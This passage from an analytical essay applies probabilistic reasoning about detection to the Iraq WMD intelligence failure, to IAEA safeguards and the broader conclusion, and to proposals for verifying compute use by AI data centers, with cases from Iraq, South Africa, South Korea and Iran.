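The agencies' claims implied that inspectors should have had a fair chance of finding something, because hundreds of tons of chemical agent, much of it recently made, would have required factories, storage, trucks and crews. A program that large was less likely to be almost invisible. Analysts who attributed the lack of evidence to excellent concealment should therefore have lowered their estimate of the program's size.

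Analysts should have given the most weight to findings at particular sites. Amiriyah was part of the case for a biological program, so when inspectors found nothing there, analysts should at least have stopped counting it as evidence. They could still have suspected that Iraq had moved the work elsewhere, but with one less reason to think the work existed.

Someone also needed to be asking whether the weapons existed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, none of the guidance given to those running human sources included instructions to find out whether Iraq had banned weapons. It was written on the assumption that Iraq had them, and it covered only production and the location of hidden stocks. A collector with those instructions who learned of an empty warehouse would naturally report that the weapons were somewhere else.

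### Four remedies

One remedy is for inspectors to state before a search what evidence they would expect a program to produce. Under a tools-only rule, they might write that a program with 5,000 chips would have a 0.7 probability of producing an unexplained power load, a gap in the chip accounts or an informant within a year. If none appeared in that time, they could not attribute the silence to brilliant concealment without admitting that 0.7 was too high. In Iraq, this practice would have required analysts to describe in advance what an innocent vaccine plant would look like.

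Publishing the list would tell a violator what to avoid, so inspectors could instead leave a sealed copy with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text that would expose any later change. This remedy cannot stop a suspicious government from writing 0.05 beside every kind of program. But everyone would then know, before paying for the search, that finding nothing could not reassure that government.

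A second remedy is to assign a separate prior to the possibility that a program is well hidden. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% prior that a program exists, and thinks that a fifth of programs would hide well enough to reduce d to 0.05, while the rest would have a d of 0.7. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a program exists falls to 4.6%, and well-hidden programs account for 44% of that. Another observer, who decides after the search that any program must have been well hidden, stays at about 9.5% because she has moved four-fifths of her suspicion, without evidence, to programs the search could hardly detect.

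The estimate should also reflect that a team hiding well, by avoiding known suppliers, prominent experts and large power loads, will usually work more slowly and on a smaller scale. An effort to deceive may also leave traces. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the agencies had no unambiguous reporting of either active Iraqi programs or a vigorous effort to hide them, and that they used each assumption to support the other.

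The conclusion then depends on the share of programs that hide well, and there may be little evidence of how large that share is. Iraq's earlier success at concealment would have justified a high estimate, so this remedy alone might not have changed many minds in 2002. It would help least with small AI teams, which are hard to detect even when they aren't hiding.

Inspectors can also make hiding harder by giving short notice and visiting places that the inspected party did not choose. A competent violator who decides what inspectors see can keep d at zero however many sites they visit, but can't be sure of avoiding inspectors who choose sites at random. Short notice helps when removing the evidence takes longer than the warning allows. Moving thousands of chips out of a building might take days, but a team could delete an agent's software in minutes.

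One way around this is to inspect records of past activity. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes devices that copy the network traffic of a data center's AI servers. The devices send the other side only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the full records. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching records into a secure on-site system, which checks them against the rules and discloses only the agreed result. If the operator had altered a record, it would not match its hash.

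Random sampling of this kind could work well against a small program. Suppose one record in 10,000 comes from a forbidden agent and auditors check 1,000 random records a day. They have a 9.5% chance of drawing at least one of the agent's records on any given day, and a 95% chance over 30 days. If they recognize an agent's record only half the time, their chance of recognizing at least one over 30 days is 78%. However, the scheme covers only monitored machines. Cankaya calls the problem of unknown data centers very important but leaves it outside the proposal.

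The most direct way to measure d, the chance that a search detects an existing program, is to plant test cases. A government could let a separate team set up mock programs on its territory without telling the analysts where they were. If the analysts found 12 of 20, the best estimate of d would be 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.81. If a real search with the same methods and no false alarms then found nothing, a 10% prior probability that a program exists would fall to 4.3% (2.1% to 6.6% across the interval). If the analysts found none of the 20 mock programs, the rule of three would give an approximate 95% upper bound of 0.15 for d, and their failure to find a real program would be weak evidence that none exists.

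The team could also plant innocent activity that looked suspicious, to measure f. It would have to repeat the tests whenever collection changed, as collection did in Iraq when satellite coverage doubled.

Test cases would constrain the estimates more than the other remedies, but they measure d only for programs like the ones planted. People pretending to run an illegal program don't fear prison, and they may not think of the trick a real violator would use. A violator who learned which mock programs the analysts had missed could copy them. The Robb-Silberman commission wanted groups of contrarian analysts who were "licensed to be troublesome", and warned that these groups should not merely argue for a harder line. Such a group could design the tests, with some members trying to build mock programs that nobody would find and others looking for innocent explanations of what the analysts reported.

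### Deterring the violator

Inspectors might manage with a moderate chance of detection, d, if a violator stood to lose a great deal. Cankaya draws on a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell of a "covert adversary", who will cheat but wants to avoid getting caught. Unlike an open attacker, who can try as often as he likes, a covert one has to escape every check because a single failure exposes him. He is therefore deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by his loss from exposure is greater than his expected gain.

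Let G be the value of a program that stays hidden and L the loss if inspectors expose it. Assuming that an exposed program is worth nothing, cheating doesn't pay when (1 − d)G is less than dL, which means that

d > G / (G + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, any d above 0.1 should deter him. If they are equal, d must exceed 0.5.

Deterrence lowers the prior probability that a covert program exists. If it lowered that probability from 10% to 2%, a search with a 50% chance of detecting a program (d = 0.5) and no false alarms would lower it further, to 1%, if it found nothing. Without deterrence, the same result would leave the probability at 5.3%. Most of the drop from 10% to 1% therefore comes from deterrence, before the search begins.

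That improvement depends on a judgment about how the other side thinks, and that kind of judgment failed in Iraq. Saddam had good reason to prove that he had disarmed, yet he kept up the appearance of having weapons. Jervis cites a finding that by late 2002 Saddam had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack. A ruler who misjudged the penalty for appearing to cheat might also misjudge the penalty for cheating. Even a violator who calculates correctly may respond to a larger penalty by choosing a smaller program, as in the table at the start of this section.

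### False alarms and doubtful penalties

A reader commenting on Cankaya's paper objected that the covert-adversary argument works only if an alarm really means that someone is cheating. Cankaya acknowledges that when a record fails to match its hash, the cause could be evasion, faulty checking software or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. Violators have less to fear if they can blame every alarm on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

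Deterrence makes this problem worse. Suppose a real program has a 0.5 chance of setting off an alarm (d), and the chance of a false alarm when there is no program (f) is 0.1. With a prior of 10%, an alarm raises the probability of a program to 36%. If deterrence has lowered the prior to 2%, the same alarm raises it only to 9%, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Few governments would impose a ruinous penalty on that basis. If they punished only one in ten of the real violations that set off an alarm, a violator's chance of punishment would be 0.05. A violator could then expect to gain from cheating even if the loss from punishment were nine times the gain from going unpunished.

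Punishing every alarm would also punish innocent parties. A compliant party would then lose fL on average, so a party will comply only if (1 − d)G is less than (d − f)L. If d is 0.15 and there are no false alarms, the loss must be about six times the gain. If f is 0.1, it must be more than 17 times the gain. If f were as high as d, no penalty could deter anyone, since honest parties would be punished as often as cheats.

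Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing beforehand on the stages of an investigation that would attribute each alarm to error or malice. Suppose the investigation lowered the probability of a false alarm, f, from 0.1 to 0.005 and the probability of detecting a real program, d, from 0.5 to 0.4. With a prior of 2%, an alarm that the investigation did not dismiss would raise the probability of a program to 62%. That is well short of proof, but it could justify demanding access to a site.

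The violator must also expect the other side to carry out the penalty. A government may hesitate to punish a major trading partner or a country with nuclear weapons. If the violator sees only a one-in-five chance of punishment, a loss of nine times the gain deters no more than a certain loss of 1.8 times the gain, and the d needed for deterrence rises from 0.1 to 0.36. For a tools-only rule, nobody can yet estimate L, because no agreement specifies what would happen to a state that secretly built agents.

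## How the IAEA reaches its broader conclusion

The IAEA decides in advance what a clean inspection would prove, which the analysts who misjudged Iraq had not done. Every year it reviews the evidence on each state where it applies safeguards. These are the accounting, inspections and monitoring that check whether nuclear material stays out of weapons. If the state has accepted enough scrutiny and the review finds no sign of diversion or hidden work, the IAEA concludes that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This finding is called the broader conclusion, and it comes close to an official statement that the state has no covert nuclear program.

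### What the basic agreement covers

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). The state first reports all of this material, and inspectors verify the inventory. The state then reports changes, which inspectors also check. Most of these procedures don't apply to uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, although the state must report certain imports and exports of it.

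Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. By long-standing convention, this is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Like the design prevalence in a survey for animal disease, the significant quantity sets the size of the problem that the checks are designed to detect. Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a loss, traditionally within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing.

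The operator of a plant that handles tonnes of powder or liquid can never account for every gram. For each such plant with more than one significant quantity in stock or passing through, the IAEA routinely compares the operator's figures with its own measurements and tests statistically whether the differences are larger than measurement error would explain. This is its basis for concluding that nobody diverted declared material from the plant.

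The agreement also requires the IAEA to confirm that the state declared everything, but it gives inspectors limited means of doing so. Under the basic agreement, the IAEA can study satellite images and take some environmental samples, which improves its chances of noticing hidden work. But the IAEA says it cannot give "credible assurance" about undeclared material and activities with these powers alone.

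For some small states, even the basic agreement was largely inactive. Under a small quantities protocol written in 1974, a state with little or no nuclear material did not have to submit the initial inventory, and the IAEA's right to inspect was suspended. The IAEA's board revised the text in 2005 to restore both the inventory requirement and the right to inspect, but 21 states, including Saudi Arabia, still had the old version at the end of 2023. The IAEA nevertheless reported that year that it had found no sign of diversion in them and concluded that their declared material remained in peaceful activities. It then stopped drawing conclusions for states with the old protocol, although the evidence about them had not become more worrying. It had decided that finding no sign of diversion could not support a conclusion where it had no working right to inspect.

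### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts a protocol based on this model must also declare activities that a weapons program would need but that may not involve nuclear material. These activities include mining uranium, some kinds of research, manufacturing centrifuge parts, and trading in specialized equipment. Each new declaration gives inspectors another chance to find a contradiction. For example, a state that makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant would have to explain where the parts go.

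The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside their regular inspections. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a nuclear site that they are already visiting. At these places they can wipe surfaces and send the swipes to a laboratory. Handling uranium leaves particles that are hard to remove completely, and inspectors have found them this way at places in Iran that the government had never declared.

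The IAEA sends samples to its own laboratories and to a network of 26 qualified laboratories, including some in the United States, Russia and China (*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). It regularly checks the laboratories' accuracy by having them analyze comparable material. A suspicious government might find a laboratory result easier to accept than an intelligence report because rival states take part in the same quality checks.

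### Deciding where to look

Inspectors cannot take swipe samples from every building in a country, so the IAEA works out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, which it calls acquisition paths. On one path, the state might take low-enriched uranium from a declared fuel plant and enrich it further in a secret centrifuge plant. Another path might start at an undeclared mine and use only undeclared facilities.

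For each state, a group of IAEA specialists estimates how long every path would take. To make these estimates consistent, experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity and a list of the equipment and knowledge required. Paths of two years or less count as near term, those between two and five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term. The IAEA sets higher detection goals for short paths and for those that use plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the technologies that produce them.

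The group then breaks each path into steps. Detecting a particular step is a "technical objective", and the group sets a performance target for each objective. For steps at declared sites, it chooses the type, frequency and intensity of inspections that should meet the target. For hidden steps, it relies on complementary access and analysis at headquarters, where staff look for signs of secret work on sensitive technologies and periodically reassess what the state can build.

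An invented example shows why it helps to think in steps. Suppose a path has three steps, which inspectors would detect with independent probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They would miss all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.28, so d is 0.72 although no single step is easy to detect. A second path has only two steps, with detection probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a d of 0.28. A government that knew this would take the second path, and inspectors who averaged the two would overestimate their chance of detecting it. The IAEA sets goals for each path to prevent this kind of gap.

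The resulting plan is the state-level safeguards approach. Several layers of senior managers and a committee in the safeguards department review it before the deputy director general for safeguards approves it. The IAEA also consults the state's nuclear authority, particularly about practical arrangements for inspections. Consultation helps inspectors get into facilities, but it also reveals something about the plan to the state. Randomizing inspections limits how useful that knowledge is to the state.

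In 2014 there were 53 customized plans, all for states that already had the broader conclusion, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. By the end of 2023 there were plans for 135 states with comprehensive agreements, and those states held 97% of the safeguarded nuclear material in all states with such agreements. The 97% includes only material that inspectors already know about, so it doesn't measure how much of a hidden program they would see.

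The IAEA revised its method in 2024 to make plans for similar states more consistent. By mid-2025 it had applied the new method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion, and was still adapting it for the others. For almost all of the 45, the average number of inspections and other field visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA noted that this was consistent with the need to stay within existing resources, and it considers cost-effectiveness when it sets targets for the chance of detection. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether its budget, rather than the level of detection other governments need, determines those targets.

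### Testing the information for consistency

The same group then compares the state's declarations with inspection results, and both with outside information such as satellite images, trade records, published sources and material from third parties. It looks for contradictions. If a state reported that a reactor had been idle, but images showed warm water leaving its cooling system, the IAEA would want an explanation.

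Such images are useful even where inspectors have no access, but they leave more doubt. In late 2023 the IAEA saw a strong flow of apparently warm water from a new reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. It judged this consistent with the reactor having started up, but said it could not confirm what the reactor was doing without going there. Its inspectors have not verified anything in the country since April 2009, and it draws no conclusion about North Korea at all.

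The group must address every anomaly before it can complete an evaluation. It also checks whether the state submitted the required information and let inspectors in, so a refusal isn't counted as an inspection that found nothing wrong.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. Spread evenly over 190 states, that would be about five samples and 15 images each, a very thin search of a large country. The IAEA depends on path analysis to concentrate its effort where a program would be most likely to leave traces.

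The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. The equipment rarely failed, but this figure is not the probability of detecting a covert program, which might operate entirely out of the cameras' view.

### From "no indication" to a conclusion

After the evaluation, the IAEA chooses between two main findings for a state with a comprehensive agreement.

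| | Finding on declared material | Broader conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
| Agreements required | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Comprehensive safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol |
| No indication that anyone diverted declared material | Required | Required |
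| No indication of undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Required | Required |
| No indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Not part of the finding | Required |
| Evaluation of the whole state | Need not be complete | Must be complete |

The word "all" makes the second finding much stronger. A state can receive the first while serious doubts remain about what it has hidden. Iran received the first finding for 2023, although questions about undeclared material there were unresolved.

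The IAEA relies on an absence of evidence when it moves from "no indication" to "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It draws this conclusion only after it has had the access that an Additional Protocol provides, completed its evaluation and found nothing that "in its judgement" would raise a safeguards concern. Inspectors may have found puzzling results, as long as they resolved them. In drawing the conclusion, the IAEA therefore decides to treat the remaining possibility of a hidden program as small enough to disregard.

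The IAEA also looks for signs of undeclared nuclear work in states without an Additional Protocol, and would report any it found. When it finds none, it still limits its conclusion to declared material, because it has less access in these states and thinks it would have been less likely to detect a covert program. Two countries can therefore get different findings even if the IAEA found no signs of undeclared work in either. In effect, the IAEA is applying a likelihood ratio, although it doesn't express it as a number.

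The war has also kept Ukraine from receiving the broader conclusion. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw it. Conditions outside the government's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. They had found nothing that raised a proliferation concern, and the IAEA could still draw its finding on declared material. But neither this nor Ukraine's good behavior could make up for the places inspectors were unable to check.

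The IAEA's staff, called the Secretariat, draws the conclusions and reports them to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. Governments can debate the report, as the EU did in June 2026, but they don't vote on whether each state should receive the broader conclusion, so the finding is somewhat independent of alliances and rivalries. The evidence is not wholly independent, since some comes from the state under review and some may come from other governments.

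Each conclusion covers one calendar year, and the IAEA has to review the evidence again for the next. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for a fourth year running. The findings for 2025 came out around the middle of 2026, but they could not rule out a program that had begun in January 2026.

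### Why the conclusion carries no probability

The IAEA uses detection probabilities for some of its work, such as deciding how many items on an inventory to check. Estimating the probability that no covert program exists would be much harder. An inspector can calculate the chance of picking a tampered item from a list of 12,000, but nobody has a list of secret plants from which to measure how many the IAEA misses. Adding up the performance targets would not solve this, because they are goals for detecting particular steps, and the result would depend on whether analysts had thought of the path a violator chose.

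To estimate the probability that a program exists, the IAEA would also need a prior. It would have to publish how suspicious it was of each member state before considering the year's evidence, and the state would object. In its path analysis, the IAEA avoids this problem by assessing what a state is technically able to do and how quickly, without estimating whether the government wants a bomb. The IAEA says this lets it differentiate between states without discriminating against any of them. The result is an assessment of the search, which other governments must combine with their own suspicions.

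Governments cannot calculate precisely how much the broader conclusion should lower their suspicion, because it comes with no minimum value of d, the probability that the IAEA's search would find a covert program if one existed. Suppose a government starts with a 5% suspicion that a neighbor has a covert program, and there are no false alarms. If d was 0.5, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to 2.6%. If d was 0.9, the suspicion falls to 0.5%, but the IAEA would publish the same sentence in both cases.

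The wording also does not show how different the cases are. For 2023 the IAEA drew the same conclusion for Japan and the Holy See. Japan has a large nuclear industry, including a site at Rokkasho where the IAEA helps run a laboratory. Hardly anyone would have suspected the Holy See of a covert nuclear program before the IAEA looked. Confidence in the conclusion therefore depends much more on how well inspections work for Japan than for the Holy See, where it rests mostly on how unlikely a program was to begin with.

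One argument for the IAEA's approach is that a precise number could mislead readers more than no number would. An estimate of 98% would look like a measurement even if analysts had guessed its main inputs, and governments might argue over a one-point change from the year before. With a fixed sentence and published conditions, governments at least know what the IAEA had to do before using the sentence. The IAEA could also publish ranges for d against particular hidden facilities, but a violator might use them to choose the facility that inspectors were least likely to find.

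### How many states have the conclusion

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137. It was still evaluating another 61, so it limited its finding for them to declared material.

Those two figures add up to 136. A breakdown by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that the missing state had both agreements but also had the old small quantities protocol, so the IAEA drew no conclusion about it. The IAEA's lists imply that this was Kyrgyzstan. Fourteen more states had the old protocol and no Additional Protocol. The IAEA could draw the finding on declared material for the remaining 31 states without an Additional Protocol.

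The figures for 2025 appeared in mid-2026. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, gives them in detail.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States where the IAEA applied safeguards | 189 | 190 | 190 |
| States with a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol | 136 | 137 | 138 |
| Broader conclusion | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Evaluation still under way, finding on declared material | 62 | 61 | 63 |
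| No Additional Protocol, finding on declared material | 45 | 31 | 32 |
| No conclusion because of the old small quantities protocol | 0 | 15 | 11 |

For 2025, the 75 and 63 do add up to the 138 states with both agreements. Kyrgyzstan and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had both updated their small quantities protocols and joined the states under evaluation, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had also brought an Additional Protocol into force. One of the 44 states without an Additional Protocol is still unaccounted for, since 32 and 11 make only 43. It is evidently Iran, where the IAEA could draw no conclusion about some previously declared material.

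The fall from 45 to 31 countries between 2023 and 2024 came mainly from the change of policy on the old protocol, rather than from a sudden loss of confidence in 14 countries. Anyone comparing these statistics over time has to separate changes in what states did from changes in what the IAEA was willing to infer.

The table also omits the states where the IAEA's task is much narrower. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specified material and facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty let the IAEA monitor selected facilities. The IAEA does not claim that any of these eight countries lacks an undeclared nuclear program, and several of them openly have nuclear weapons.

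### How long states wait

States can wait more than a decade for their first broader conclusion. Morocco's Additional Protocol entered into force in 2011, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for 2024. The United Arab Emirates' protocol entered into force in 2010, and according to Rasheed, the IAEA first drew the conclusion for 2022. Two cases are too few to establish a typical wait, and some states have waited much less.

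States appear to be moving slowly from evaluation to the broader conclusion. The IAEA drew the conclusion for 74 states in 2022 and 75 in 2025, while the number under evaluation rose from 60 to 63. These are net figures, so a few states may have gained the conclusion while others lost it. Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026, which will probably increase the number under evaluation.

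A long wait is weak evidence of wrongdoing. At the end of 2023 the IAEA had customized plans for 39 of the waiting states, and 27 of those had small quantities protocols, which are for states with few or no nuclear activities. Some states have not set up a national system for accounting for nuclear material. In others, the responsible authority lacks legal powers, staff or technical skill. The IAEA says such weaknesses affect its work, and they could plausibly delay an evaluation even when a state has nothing to hide. But a state with a hidden program might also give slow and incomplete answers, so an outsider who knows only that an evaluation is still under way cannot tell which explanation is right.

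### Fewer inspections as a reward

A state that receives the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, in which the IAEA combines its powers under both agreements and adjusts how often and how intensively it inspects declared sites. This often means fewer routine inspections. The JAEA counted 71 of the 75 states with the conclusion under this system for 2024. The other four may have been waiting for the IAEA to complete the necessary arrangements.

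Many paths to a bomb need a hidden plant. Someone who steals spent fuel from a reactor must still extract the plutonium, and someone who steals low-enriched uranium must enrich it further. If the IAEA is confident that there is no secret plant for either job, detecting a theft at a declared site is less urgent, so inspectors can check that site less often. This saves the state trouble and the IAEA money, which gives both a reason to complete the evaluation.

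But last year's conclusion then helps to justify a lighter search this year. In the earlier example, with yearly searches, a d of 0.5 and a 2% yearly chance of a new start, the probability of a program levelled off at about 2%. If lighter inspections reduced d to 0.4, it would level off at 3.1%. Confidence would be no worse only if the yearly chance of a new start were also lower, at about 1.3%. The chance may well be that low in many states with the broader conclusion, but the earlier finding cannot show that it is that low under a new government with different aims.

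The IAEA has some protection against this problem. It keeps its powers under the Additional Protocol, repeats the evaluation of the whole state every year, and can withhold the next conclusion. Lighter inspections at declared sites also free staff to look for undeclared ones. Whether this trade-off raises or lowers overall d depends on how much of the saved effort goes into that search.

### A trigger in Security Council resolution 2231

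In July 2015 the Security Council also tied some restrictions on Iran to the broader conclusion. Resolution 2231 endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, which limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), asked the IAEA's director general to report to the Council as soon as the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for Iran. Under an annex, restrictions on conventional arms would last up to five years and those on ballistic missiles up to eight, but either set would end sooner if the IAEA reported the conclusion first.

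A yes-or-no finding suits this purpose better than a probability. Diplomats can write a date or an official report into a resolution, and everyone can see whether it has arrived. A trigger of 95% probability that Iran had no covert program would have given each side a reason to dispute the prior and every estimate of d. The disadvantage is that Iran stood to gain from an early conclusion and its opponents from a late one, so both had a motive to pressure the IAEA staff who would draw it.

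The negotiators also set fixed dates on which the restrictions would expire, even if the IAEA never reached the broader conclusion. This protected Iran against an endless evaluation, but it meant that a restriction could end without anyone showing that Iran had no hidden material.

The IAEA had to complete its evaluation of the entire country before it could draw the broader conclusion, but a single issue could justify a warning. The resolution required the director general to report at any time if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that an issue directly affected Iran's commitments.

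Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the IAEA lost the access it needs for the broader conclusion and never sent the report that would have ended the restrictions early. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board that November described the earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran as "back in effect".

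## How IAEA conclusions have held up

The IAEA does not give a detection probability with its broader conclusion, but governments can compare what inspectors found in a state with what later became known. This comparison is possible for only a few states, and in most of them the IAEA had less access than the broader conclusion requires.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it declared. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Tamuz reactor at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, because it believed the reactor was meant for a weapons program. The IAEA's board condemned the attack and said it still had confidence in safeguards. Gruemm, who ran the safeguards department, defended the inspections in print. He argued that inspectors shouldn't speculate about a state's intentions and have to allow for diversion everywhere,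 just as airport guards can't exempt well-dressed passengers. Two inspectors visited Tuwaitha that November and were satisfied with what they found.

Ten years later, after the Gulf War, a British minister told Parliament that those inspections had not indicated any significant diversion of safeguarded material, but that Iraq had still got around safeguards while trying to develop a nuclear weapon (Hansard, 1991). Both statements were true, because most of the weapons program did not use the material that inspectors were counting.

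Even after its defeat, Iraq tried to keep the program hidden. In April 1991 it sent the UN a declaration that covered only the nuclear material it had declared before the war. The declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that produced uranium concentrate. According to an IAEA account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq's omissions included two plants that prepared uranium for enrichment, two sites for enriching it with electromagnets, and the sites where Iraq meant to develop and produce the weapons. The first inspection team flew to Baghdad in mid-May. That team and later ones had the right to go anywhere in the country, and a defector's information helped them find the enrichment equipment.

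The old inspections had therefore provided good evidence about declared material and almost none about the rest of the country. For example, if a violator would use declared material only one time in ten, even perfect measurements of that material can't raise the overall probability of detection, d, above 0.1.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to make a bomb from declared material, the enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Wartime damage stopped the program before Iraq diverted any of the fuel. In a 1995 document, the IAEA judged that using the fuel this way would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation", but accepted that the plan could have shortened Iraq's path to a bomb. Even an obvious diversion would therefore have been dangerous if it happened soon after an inspection.

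An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* later said the whole community had made a mistake by not looking for undeclared activities, and described the Additional Protocol as the eventual remedy. Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 already had wider powers than the protocol provides. Their finding in early 2003 that Iraq had not revived its nuclear program turned out to be right.

### Reconstructing South Africa's past

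South Africa concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September 1991, after enriching uranium for more than a decade. The IAEA's member states wanted to know whether its first inventory was complete, so inspectors had to judge whether a list drawn up in 1991 accounted for everything the country had ever produced. The IAEA gave its initial answer in 1992, in its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*.

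According to three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, inspectors examined operating and accounting records from the years of production to work out what kinds of material there had been, and how much. South Africa's industry was large, so this took a great deal of work. It also required the government's help, because inspectors needed to enter disused plants and search their archives.

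The central check is a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium called tails. All the uranium-235 that enters must be in the product, the tails or the recorded losses. If inspectors know how much uranium entered the plant and how much uranium-235 remains in the tails, they can calculate how much product there should be and compare it with the declared stock.

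A small error in the recorded uranium-235 content of a plant's tails can put the material balance off by more than one significant quantity (25 kg). If a hypothetical plant has left 300 tonnes of tails, and its operators recorded the content as 0.41% when it is really 0.40%, the balance is off by 30 kg. Inspectors can reduce the error by sampling the tails again and by comparing the daily logs with what the plant could physically have produced, but they can't eliminate it. Anyone reconstructing a data center's past work from its logs and power bills would face the same limit.

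On 24 March 1993 President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. A participant in the later inspections, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2023), counts seven devices. By the time inspectors arrived in 1991, South Africa had melted down the uranium from the weapons and added it to the stock it declared. Even a complete inventory could thus fail to reveal that South Africa had once had a weapons program.

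Inspectors then also had to verify that South Africa had dismantled its weapons. The country had destroyed many of the weapons' technical documents but kept records of enriched uranium moving between the enrichment plant and the weapons maker. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared, meaning that any difference was within the estimate's margin of error. The IAEA therefore could not rule out that a small quantity was missing.

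South Africa wanted to be believed, and its cooperation made up for the years without inspectors. North Korea cooperated less when the IAEA checked its first inventory in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but laboratory samples indicated that it had done so several times, and it refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have held waste from this work. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training transcript from the American laboratory PNNL, says that experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol.

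### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The Additional Protocol took effect in South Korea in February 2004. That August, the government told the IAEA about experiments it had never declared. In 2000, scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%. Further investigation showed that scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s and that South Korea had produced roughly 150 kg of natural uranium metal without reporting it. The government said it had not authorized the laser experiments.

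South Korea's experiments produced less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity of plutonium and less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity of enriched uranium. But the country was under comprehensive safeguards the whole time, and inspectors continued to check its declared material while the plutonium experiment stayed secret for more than 20 years and the laser experiments for four.

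South Korea disclosed the laser work partly because the protocol required it to declare research. Once that duty applied, officials had to either disclose the work or sign a declaration they knew was incomplete. The IAEA had also found traces of plutonium in samples from an old research site, and had asked to visit the laser laboratory before the protocol gave it the right to do so. This case doesn't show how often inspectors would catch a government that was prepared to sign a false declaration and clean up the laboratory first.

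In November 2004 the IAEA's board called South Korea's failures a serious concern, but it did not find the country in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. The IAEA continued its evaluation and first drew the broader conclusion about South Korea for 2007. An earlier secret experiment therefore doesn't permanently disqualify a state if the IAEA accepts the explanation and finds no sign that the work continued.

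### Traces of an old program in Iran

The IAEA has never drawn the broader conclusion for Iran. Its doubts in recent years centered on four undeclared sites. In 2018 Israel obtained part of Iran's nuclear archive, and that September its prime minister publicly identified one of the sites, Turquzabad, as a secret store. The IAEA began questioning Iran about the sites in 2019. The table is based on the IAEA's February 2025 report to its board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

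| Site | What the IAEA thinks happened there | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Varamin | A pilot plant processed uranium ore and converted uranium between 1999 and 2003 | Processed uranium particles in 2020, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004 |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored containers of nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both | Several kinds of uranium particle in 2019, after months of scraping and landscaping |
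| Marivan | Explosive experiments prepared for the use of neutron detectors | Processed uranium particles in 2020 |
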